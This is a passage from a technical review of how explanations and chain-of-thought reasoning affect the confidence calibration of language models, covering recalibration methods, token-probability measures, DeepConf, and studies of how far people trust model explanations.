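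Examples in the prompt can produce the same benefit. Yoon and colleagues gave ordinary models three solved trivia questions with long, exploratory reasoning. For GLM-4, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while accuracy rose by less than 2 points. For Qwen2.5-32B, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 with no change in accuracy. So the kind of explanation in a few-shot prompt can affect stated confidence even when it has little effect on the answers.

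Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve calibration. When the researchers made reasoning models continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, there was no reliable improvement. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied problems with several solutions in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*. On such problems, a model can be too certain that its list of solutions is complete. Short explanations led to marked overconfidence, and long ones reduced it through exploration and self-reflection.

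Most of the disagreement therefore arises because the two papers make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mainly compare exploratory reasoning with little or none, whereas Mei and colleagues compare more reasoning with less in models that already reason. Some exploration can improve calibration even if further reasoning makes a model more confident in its remaining wrong answers.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

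Stated confidence also depends on whether an answer appears as the model's own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open instruction-tuned models questions from MMLU and put one of the four options as the answer in either the model's previous reply or the user's message. They did this for every option and asked for confidence in three ways: with P(True), as a percentage, and as a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own.

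| Way of asking | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | +15.8 points | +0.098 | +7.6 points |
| Percentage | +18.1 points | +0.179 | +11.2 points |
| Phrase | +26.8 points | +0.261 | +22.2 points |

The size of the effect varied greatly. With percentages, it was 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B and 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared on school math, common misconceptions and open-ended questions, but was usually smaller there.

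Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into a user message before asking for its confidence. This reduces overconfidence but may not make the confidence better at identifying errors. Each question has four options and exactly one is right, so average confidence across the options should be 25%. It was between about 50% and 79% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 34% and 61% when they appeared as the user's. Confidence was so far above 25% that almost any general reduction would lower ECE. The researchers found no clear difference in the effect between right and wrong answers, and don't report AUROC.

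The researchers also chose the "own" answers, so the models hadn't reached them by reasoning. With percentages, the wording changed too, from "the answer" to "your answer". In Ni's experiment, where the prompt included full reasoning, the supposed author barely affected whether a model changed its answer. Authorship may matter less when there is reasoning to assess, but the two experiments can't settle this because they measured different things.

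### Checking the reasoning in a new session

Mei and colleagues tested a more elaborate way to separate answering from judging, which they call introspective uncertainty quantification. A model first answers a question and states its confidence. In a new session, the model is given the reasoning and the answer, and states how likely the answer is to be right without changing the answer. In one example, a model asked when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from Richard Serra answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the right year was 1969. In the second session, the model noted that the reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses and put the confidence at 20%.

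Three prompts were tested for the second session on GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA. A neutral prompt slightly raised the average expected calibration error (ECE). A prompt that asked the model to find flaws lowered it, as did a version that also hid the model's first confidence. The improvement was largest on SimpleQA, where the models were right less than 40% of the time. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

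Asking a model to find flaws may lower its confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, which would still improve ECE if the model was overconfident. On StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, the prompt that hid the first confidence slightly worsened ECE. Mei and colleagues report no measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is unclear whether the models recognize faulty reasoning in the second session or are just more cautious.

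## Correcting the confidence of explained answers

Asking a model to find flaws in its own reasoning relies on the same model that may have made the mistake. If developers have a source text, they can instead check whether the explanation is true by comparing it with that text. If they can read the token probabilities, they can measure confidence over the whole explanation instead of the answer alone. If they can collect some questions with known answers, they can adjust the raw confidence to fit the accuracy they observe on those questions.

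### Explanations that fit the answer but not the facts

Ye and Durrett studied whether a false explanation is a sign of a wrong answer. They used three tasks, with 250 test questions each. In the first, a synthetic reading puzzle, the model reads short statements, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and must say who hangs out with a student. In the second, it answers questions that require facts from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs mixed in. In the third, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with labels only, explain-then-answer and answer-then-explain, in that order.

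| Model | Reading puzzles | Two-paragraph questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 40.5; 29.6; 40.2 | 49.7; 52.6; 43.3 | 44.0; 39.3; 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5; 47.1; 51.3 | 49.1; 54.1; 48.7 | 43.3; 40.4; 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | 54.8; 58.5; 53.6 | 53.2; 58.2; 51.5 | 56.8; 41.8; 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0; 86.9; 81.1 | 77.7; 82.4; 77.2 | 69.1; 75.6; 69.4 |

Explain-then-answer was the best style for text-davinci-002 on every task. For the three weaker models, it helped on the two-paragraph questions and hurt on the sentence pairs.

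Ye and Durrett then checked two properties of the explanations. An explanation is factual if it agrees with the source text, and consistent if it leads to the answer the model gave. In one consistent but nonfactual explanation, InstructGPT wrote that a manga series has 64 chapters and answered 64, but the text gave that number for a different series. In a factual but inconsistent one, it stated that one man was born in 1835 and another in 1808, then named the man born in 1835 as the older.

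The table shows the results for InstructGPT. The last column is the share of questions where a factual explanation came with a right answer or a nonfactual one with a wrong answer.

| Task and order | Right | Factual | Consistent | Factuality matches correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, explain-then-answer | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| Puzzles, answer-then-explain | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
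| Two paragraphs, explain-then-answer | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% | 80.0% |
| Two paragraphs, answer-then-explain | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% | 77.6% |

Ye and Durrett conclude that explanations fit the answer more often than they fit the facts. This doesn't hold on the puzzles when the model explains before it answers, including for OPT and text-davinci-002. The order probably matters because a model that answers first writes an explanation to match, and on these puzzles a true explanation can hardly match a wrong answer. A model that explains first can copy two true statements that don't settle the question.

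For the puzzles, a simple program can check every explanation against the text. Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers in the answer-then-explain style and took the first one with a factual explanation. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

### A calibrator with an overlap score

Explanations in ordinary language rarely copy the source word for word, so Ye and Durrett approximated factuality by counting shared words. For the sentence pairs, the score v is the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the first sentence of the pair. For the two-paragraph questions, they found the best-matching paragraph P for each sentence E of the explanation and used the lowest result:

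v = min over E of ( max over P of |E ∩ P| / |E| )

If 9 of the 10 words in one sentence appear in a single paragraph, and 6 of the 8 words in the other sentence do, v is 0.75. A small linear model, the calibrator, then combines v with the probabilities p of the labels:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here [p; v] is the list of label probabilities with v added at the end. The calibrator learns the weights W and b from labelled examples. With three labels, that makes 15 numbers. Without v, the same formula gives a calibrator that uses only the probabilities. These are InstructGPT's results on the sentence pairs with 128 labelled examples, 32 of which were also in the prompt:

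| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels only | 56.8% |
| Answer-then-explain | 59.4% |
| Answer-then-explain, calibrator without v | 65.4% |
| Answer-then-explain, calibrator with v | 68.5% |

Checking the explanation contributed only 3.1 points of the 11.7-point gain, while refitting the probabilities contributed 6.0. With 32 labelled examples, the overlap score didn't help (64.2% with it and 64.4% without).

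These figures are accuracies because this calibrator can change which label is chosen. On the two-paragraph questions, it changed only the confidence in a fixed answer, so the measure there is AUC, which Xia and colleagues also used. The AUC was 59.6 with labels only, 64.4 with explain-then-answer, and 68.8 with the calibrator. The higher AUC is evidence of better discrimination, but neither accuracy nor AUC measures calibration.

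Word overlap is also a weak test of truth. The false explanation about the manga series shares most of its words with the source. Ye and Durrett acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a language model could check the explanations instead.

### Checking steps and claims

Newer methods use language models and check each step or claim separately. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) scores the factuality of every reasoning step, then has GPT-5 rewrite the answer so that it depends only on reliable steps. The average factuality score of the answers rose from 67.8% to 79.8%. The method removes doubtful content instead of giving it lower confidence.

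*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) keeps the claims in an answer and corrects their stated confidence. A language model receives the answer with a correctness label for each claim, and rewrites the confidences to be above 0.8 for correct claims, around 0.5 for uncertain ones and near 0 for incorrect ones. Because it needs these labels, the method can't be applied directly to a new, unlabeled answer.

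More elaborate checking doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), the claim-level method had an ECE of 0.200 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, compared with 0.046 for an ordinary few-shot prompt and 0.087 for a few-shot prompt with explanations. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, at 0.549 compared with 0.532 for the ordinary prompt and 0.539 for the one with explanations.

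### Averaging over the whole explanation

Token probabilities require no source text or second model. Ma and colleagues tested them on math word problems, using five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, SVAMP and GSMHard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The prompt contained one worked example, and the models wrote a solution before the final answer. The table gives the ECE of three confidence measures for two of the models.

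| Model and test | Accuracy | Answer tokens, arithmetic mean | Full sequence, arithmetic mean | Full sequence, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SVAMP | 82.7% | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.170 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 |

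Full-sequence confidence had a lower ECE than answer-token confidence in all 15 combinations of model and test with the arithmetic mean, and in 14 with the geometric mean. Answer-token confidence was so close to 1 that its ECE nearly equaled the error rate.

Ma and colleagues found that the average token probability starts out about the same for right and wrong solutions. As the text continues, it tends to rise in solutions that end in the right answer and fall in the others. No single token is enough to identify the error, but many small differences in probability add up. The geometric mean did better on GSMHard, which suggests that a few improbable steps are informative there.

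However, the low ECE on GSM8K is partly a coincidence. An ECE of 0.053 means that Llama's average full-sequence confidence on GSM8K was between 0.77 and 0.88. On GSMHard, it was about 0.81 if the model was overconfident throughout. Confidence was therefore about the same on both tests, although accuracy was 47 points lower on GSMHard. The general level of confidence depends on how predictable a solution's wording is, and for this model it happens to be close to its accuracy on GSM8K.

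P(True) was less consistent. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, adding the true-or-false question to the end of the original output gave an ECE of 0.030, compared with 0.097 for the usual separate prompt. On GSMHard, this in-place version was worse, at 0.465 compared with 0.333. It matched or beat the separate prompt in 10 of the 15 combinations, but was worse on all three tests for Llama 3.2 3B.

Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, gave the lowest ECE on GSMHard. Ma and colleagues kept the explanation fixed, ran the model over it several times with different parts switched off, and measured how much the answer's probabilities varied. This lowered Llama 3.1 8B's ECE to 0.152. But they had to choose the share of the network to switch off for each model and test, using 100 labelled examples. In that search, raising the share from 10% to 15% increased the ECE on GSM8K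 from 0.159 to 0.510, so the method depends on labelled data. It also needs about five extra runs.

### Selecting tokens by attention or disagreement

Most words in an explanation have little to do with the answer, so some methods try to measure only the tokens that do. Li, Qiang and colleagues, who treat the sum over all explanations as the model's real confidence, approximate it from a single explanation. Their method, UQAC, uses attention weights, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the model's next prediction. It has four steps:

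1. Start from the answer and find up to three earlier tokens with the highest attention weights.
2. Repeat this from the tokens just found until no new ones turn up in the explanation.
3. Keep at most ten of these tokens, choosing the ones most similar to the answer.
4. Compute the joint probability of the answer and these tokens, and add the probabilities of a few variants that each replace one token with a plausible alternative.

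They tested nine models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, harder math problems (MATH) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BBH). The table shows average ECE.

| Confidence measure | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens, arithmetic mean | 0.494 | 0.481 | 0.446 |
| UQAC without step 4's variants | 0.280 | 0.216 | 0.221 |
| UQAC | 0.336 | 0.258 | 0.242 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.289 | 0.158 | 0.316 |

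Adding the variants made ECE worse, even though it should bring the result closer to the true sum. UQAC also didn't consistently rank answers better than the answer tokens did. Its AUROC was slightly higher on GSM8K (0.613 compared with 0.609) but lower on MATH (0.695 compared with 0.742).

The evaluation favors methods that lower confidence. Li, Qiang and colleagues selected equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that is always certain has an ECE of 0.5, and almost any method that moves confidence toward the middle, such as multiplying the probabilities of ten tokens, looks like an improvement. Because of this selection, these ECEs are also not comparable with those from Ma and colleagues.

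*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the probabilities of UQAC's selected tokens matter. The study kept the selected tokens but replaced every probability with the same constant, so the score depended only on the number of tokens. With a constant of 0.9, four tokens give a score of 0.66 and ten give 0.35. On Qwen2.5 models, this usually lowered ECE further, so much of UQAC's benefit seems to come from the number of tokens.

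They therefore propose a different count. A second model reads the same explanation, and the method counts the positions m where the two models' predictions for the next token differ strongly. The count determines the confidence directly:

confidence = 0.95 − 0.09m for m up to 10, and 0.05 beyond that

Averaged over eight models and four sets of math problems, again with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this measure had an ECE of 0.130, compared with 0.424 for the arithmetic mean of all token probabilities. AUROC improved less, from 0.727 to 0.753.

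The count also works for a model whose probabilities are hidden, because two small open models can process its text instead. On AIME 2024 competition problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.408 and an AUROC of 0.855. The count alone gave 0.135 and 0.671, so calibration improved but discrimination got much worse. Raising the stated confidence to a power that grows with the count gave an ECE of 0.063 and an AUROC of 0.858.

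Two models have more chances to disagree in a longer solution, so the count may partly measure length. Li, Qiang and colleagues had already found a length effect on MATH. The joint probability of a whole response, which shrinks with every token, had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.690 for the average token probability. They attribute the difference to wrong responses being longer.

### DeepConf and the length of a trace

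The same question arises for a popular method of choosing among many reasoning traces. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced DeepConf, which looks for stretches of a trace where the model was unsure. It measures the confidence of each token position from the k most probable tokens there:

C = −(1/k) Σⱼ ln Pⱼ

This score is high when one token dominates, because the other tokens then have very negative log-probabilities. It is not a probability and can exceed 1. With k = 2, token probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 give a score of 1.97, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.69.

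DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. It can score a trace by its lowest window, by the average of its lowest 10% of windows, or by its last 2,048 tokens. It then keeps the highest-scoring traces and takes a vote weighted by their scores. The table shows accuracy with 512 traces per problem on two math contests.

| Model and contest | One trace | Majority vote | Best 10% by final tokens |
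|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |

Filtering can greatly improve accuracy, but it can also reduce it when the model is confident in the same wrong answer across the remaining traces. Weighting traces by their average confidence, without removing any, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in these tests.

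DeepConf can also save computation. It completes 16 traces, uses them to set a confidence threshold, and stops any later trace as soon as a window's confidence falls below it. This reduced the number of generated tokens by up to 84.7%.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) examined the lowest-window score in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K. Mallappa computed the score's AUROC within each problem and compared it with the AUROC of preferring shorter traces.

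| Ranking | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

For the last row, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of the trace's length, then ranked the traces by their actual score minus the predicted score. This ranking did no better than chance on either test.

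The score depends on length because it uses a minimum. A longer trace has more windows, so its lowest window is usually lower, even if its confidence is no lower overall. Averaging over a window doesn't remove the effect, because token confidence drifts slowly. On MATH500, the lowest window average fell by 0.74 as traces grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same traces to remove the slow drift, the minimum fell by only 0.15.

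Stopping weak traces early was no better than sampling fewer traces. On MATH500, at half the full compute, sampling fewer traces gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%.

This doesn't refute the DeepConf results, which come from larger models on harder problems. Only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare, and many traces were shorter than a single window. Mallappa also studied rankings within a problem, not calibration. But average confidence also fell to chance after the correction for length, so studies of full-sequence confidence should include length as a baseline, which Ma and colleagues didn't do.

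A confidence measure that works because of explanation length can still be useful if length predicts correctness on the questions where people will use it. But length also depends on the prompt, so a request for brief explanations could raise the confidence score without improving the answers.

### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration uses labelled examples to measure how often answers at each raw confidence are correct, then adjusts the confidence to match, without changing the explanation. If answers with a raw confidence of 0.99 are correct 80% of the time, recalibration changes 0.99 to 0.80.

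Temperature scaling adjusts one number, the temperature t, to minimize the loss on labelled answers. With two options, t = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.91 and a confidence of 0.90 to 0.75. The fitted temperatures for Llama 3.1 8B were 1.82 on GSM8K and 2.37 on GSMHard.

Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers. With s as the log-odds of the raw confidence, it computes:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

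The slope a makes the confidences more or less extreme, and b shifts them all up or down. Ma and colleagues applied this correction to P(True).

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve. It sorts the labelled answers by raw confidence and fits steps that never go down. Wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighboring groups. Suppose we have ten labelled answers at each of five confidences:

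| Raw confidence | Right out of 10 | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0.45 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 9 | 0.90 |

Ma and colleagues found that isotonic regression cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's answer tokens from 0.166 to 0.056 on GSM8K and from 0.622 to 0.064 on GSMHard, while temperature scaling cut it to 0.080 and 0.091. For the arithmetic mean of the answer tokens, isotonic regression had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in all 15 combinations. Isotonic regression uses a more flexible curve, and its advantage agrees with Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that scaling-binning corrected LLaMA more consistently than a single temperature did.

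These gains look smaller when we compare the Brier scores with that of a trivial baseline. If we report the model's overall accuracy a as the confidence in every answer, the Brier score is a(1 − a).

| Model and test | Raw answer tokens | After temperature scaling | Overall accuracy for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.167 | 0.134 | 0.145 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 0.606 | 0.219 | 0.228 |
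| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

The comparison slightly favors the constant in the last column, which is set to the accuracy on the test questions themselves. Recalibrated answer-token confidences were only a little better than this constant for Llama, and no better for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B gave almost the same confidence to every answer, so recalibration could do little more than lower all its confidences to its average accuracy.

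### How many labelled examples are enough

The figures above come from calibration sets of 700 to 7,473 examples, but ECE fell quickly with the first few. About 50 labelled examples substantially improved calibration for Llama 3.1 8B, and GSMHard needed fewer examples than the easier tests.

A more accurate model needs more labels to correct its confidence because a random sample of its answers contains fewer mistakes. In 50 random answers, Llama 3.1 8B would make about 32 errors on GSMHard and 9 on GSM8K. Qwen3-8B would make about 2 on GSM8K, too few to tell 96% accuracy from 90%.

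Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately including more wrong answers in the calibration set. Those answers would then need less weight in the fitting, or the mapping would underestimate accuracy.

### Moving a mapping to another test or model

A mapping describes how often one model is right at a given raw confidence on one kind of question, and it can differ between kinds of question. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Platt curve fitted on GSM8K maps a raw P(True) of 0.90 to about 0.84, and the curve fitted on GSMHard maps it to about 0.38.

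Ma and colleagues moved mappings for answer-token confidence between tests and models without refitting them. These are the results for isotonic regression, with Qwen standing for Qwen3-4B and Llama for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Fitted on | Applied to | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 |
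| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 |

A confidence mapping fitted on easy problems still helped on hard ones, though it corrected too little. One fitted on hard problems corrected too much on easy ones and left the model underconfident. Applying one model's mapping to another sometimes worked well and sometimes failed badly.

The worst failures came from temperature scaling. Qwen's temperature on GSM8K was 3.90, because it gave its answer tokens probabilities so close to 1. Applying that temperature to Llama on the same problems raised ECE from 0.166 to 0.824. This equals Llama's accuracy of 82.4%, so its confidence after scaling must have been close to zero on nearly every answer, including the right ones. A high temperature spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, and Llama's scores weren't extreme enough to keep much of it on the answer tokens.

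Ma and colleagues recommend calibration data that match the model and the difficulty of the questions. The data should also be collected with the same prompt, since explanations change both confidence and accuracy. A mapping fitted to immediate answers can't be trusted for explained ones. Contextual calibration similarly requires a new estimate for every prompt.

### Why recalibration doesn't improve the ranking

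Suppose a wrong answer has a raw confidence of 0.97 and a right one has 0.95. A mapping f that always rises with confidence keeps them in that order:

f(0.97) > f(0.95)

The same is true of every other pair, so AUROC does not change. If a system withholds the least confident 20% of its answers, it withholds the same answers before and after recalibration. But recalibrated confidence more closely matches how often answers are right, so someone who wants answers that are at least 90% likely to be right can set the cutoff at 0.90.

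Isotonic regression has flat steps, so it can give different confidences the same value. These ties can change AUROC slightly, but the mapping never ranks a right answer above a wrong one that originally had higher confidence.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* shows that rescaling confidence can lower ECE without changing AUROC. For Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Platt scaling lowered ECE from 0.386 to 0.363 and temperature scaling lowered it to 0.154, while AUROC stayed at 0.794. On TriviaQA, AUROC fell slightly, from 0.532 to 0.495 with Platt scaling and 0.505 with temperature scaling. The raw confidence carried almost no information there, so the fitted curves may have been nearly flat, with many ties after rounding.

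When some questions have more than two options, temperature scaling can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, because each scaled probability depends on the probabilities of all the options. Suppose one question has two options with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and another has a top option at 0.62 and ten others at 0.038 each. At t = 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.29, so the first question's answer now ranks higher. The new ranking may be better or worse, since t is chosen to lower the loss and not to improve the ranking.

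A correction can reliably improve the ranking of answers by confidence only if it adds information that the raw confidence lacks. In Ye and Durrett's calibrator, two answers with the same probability can get different confidences because one explanation matches the source text better. The method could therefore improve the ranking as well as change the confidence values, but it needed labelled examples to learn how much weight to give the explanation.

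## When high confidence is taken for correctness

People often don't correct a model's confidence for miscalibration before relying on it. They judge an answer by how convincing its explanation is. Evaluations, answer filters and training methods can also treat raw probabilities as measures of correctness.

### People reading an explanation

Chatbot users rarely see token probabilities, so they have to judge an answer by its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. Their experiments had three steps:

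1. A model answered a question without explaining, and the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities. They used the option letters for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for short answers.
2. The model explained the answer it had given.
3. A participant saw the question and the explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

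GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. The 301 participants, most of whom had little specialist knowledge, judged 40 answers each. On the MMLU questions they also gave their own answers, 82% of which matched the model's. When the two differed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%.

Here is how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the model explained its answer in its usual way:

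| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained information about correctness that their explanations did not convey. People's confidence also had a much higher ECE than the models' own. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models. For GPT-3.5, people's ECE was about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the topic well.

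The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimation. The researchers spread the questions evenly over the models' confidence levels, which meant including many hard ones. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of the selected questions correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%, so a participant who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

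### Length and wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the statement of certainty.

People's confidence closely followed how certain the wording sounded. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although the extra text didn't help them recognize errors. Their average AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty (0.5 is chance). Both values are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording regardless of how confident the model was.

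They then simulated a system that matches the wording to the model's confidence p, using two thresholds:

- "I am not sure" if p ≤ θ₁
- "I am somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂
- "I am sure" if p > θ₂

The researchers kept only the judgments where the wording a participant had seen happened to fit the rule. For all three models, people's calibration and discrimination were better in these judgments than with the usual explanations. No new participants used such a system, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same data, though they report that other thresholds gave similar results. People could better tell which of the model's answers were doubtful, but their own answers did not become more accurate because they didn't know enough to replace the doubtful ones.

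The match worked because the researchers measured confidence before the model explained anything. If they had used the probability of the answer token after an explanation, the system would probably have written "I am sure" in front of most wrong answers too.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they tested, why a model's explanations express more confidence than its probabilities. Post-training may favor long, assertive explanations because human raters prefer them. Or, once the model has given an answer, it may simply continue with text that fits that answer.

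### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied the kinds of explanation that current chatbots provide. Five groups of 25 people who had finished high school judged whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered difficult science and math problems from an entrance exam. Each person saw four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The third column below is calculated from the study's reported accuracy figures.

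| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full thinking trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but the evidence that this holds for wrong answers is weak. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 2 points with a trace and 5 with a one-sided argument. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences this small could easily be chance. Acceptance of right answers rose by about 15 points, which suggests that the explanations carried some information. Even so, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They accepted the fewest when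 shown arguments on both sides, but that difference could also be chance.

Other experiments found a clearer increase in misplaced trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to adopt the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong and gave an explanation without sources, only 17.2% of people's final answers were right. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) gave people a relevant fact and told them that the AI didn't have it. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (81.3% for brief reasoning, 81.7% for extensive) than when they didn't (77.3%). The length of the reasoning made no difference, unlike in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

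Explanations can also make people more confident in their own decisions without improving those decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of decisions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's prediction and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their average confidence rating rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially affected how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The effect seems to depend on the task and on how much people can check for themselves, and a convincing but false explanation is most dangerous to readers who can't check it.

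### Scores that reward certainty

An evaluation makes a similar mistake if it scores prompts by answer probability. One natural score is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over all questions. It seems more informative than accuracy because it gives partial credit. With two options, accuracy a and the same confidence q in every answer, the score is:

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

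This score has the same form as the average reward when post-training gives a point for each right answer, so it too favors complete certainty when accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 when it answers immediately, but only 75% with a confidence of 0.98 when it is given explanations.

| Measure | Immediate answer | Explained answer | Better style by this measure |
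|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% | Immediate |
| Average probability of the chosen answer | 0.80 | 0.98 | Explained |
| Average probability of the right answer | 0.68 | 0.74 | Explained |
| Average log-probability of the right answer | −0.50 | −0.99 | Immediate |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.24 | Immediate |

The explained style scores higher on both probability averages only because the model is more confident with it. The log-probability and the Brier score don't have this flaw because they are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right.

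Developers can measure a model's average confidence in its chosen answers without labelled data, but ranking models by it can favour the less accurate one. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on tasks such as labelling a prompt safe or unsafe. On one such test, the 4-billion-parameter model reasoned first and was right 74.1% of the time, with an ECE of 0.243. Nearly all its confidences were close to 1, so its average confidence was about 0.98. After fine-tuning to give the label immediately, it was right 87.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.053. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.93. A ranking by average confidence would therefore put the version that reasoned first above the fine-tuned one, although its accuracy was 13 points lower.

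### Cut-offs that let every answer through

Many systems release an answer automatically if the model is confident enough and otherwise pass it to a person or a stronger model. The right cut-off depends on the costs. If a right answer is worth G and a wrong one costs L, releasing an answer with probability p of being right pays off when:

p · G − (1 − p) · L > 0, or p > L / (G + L)

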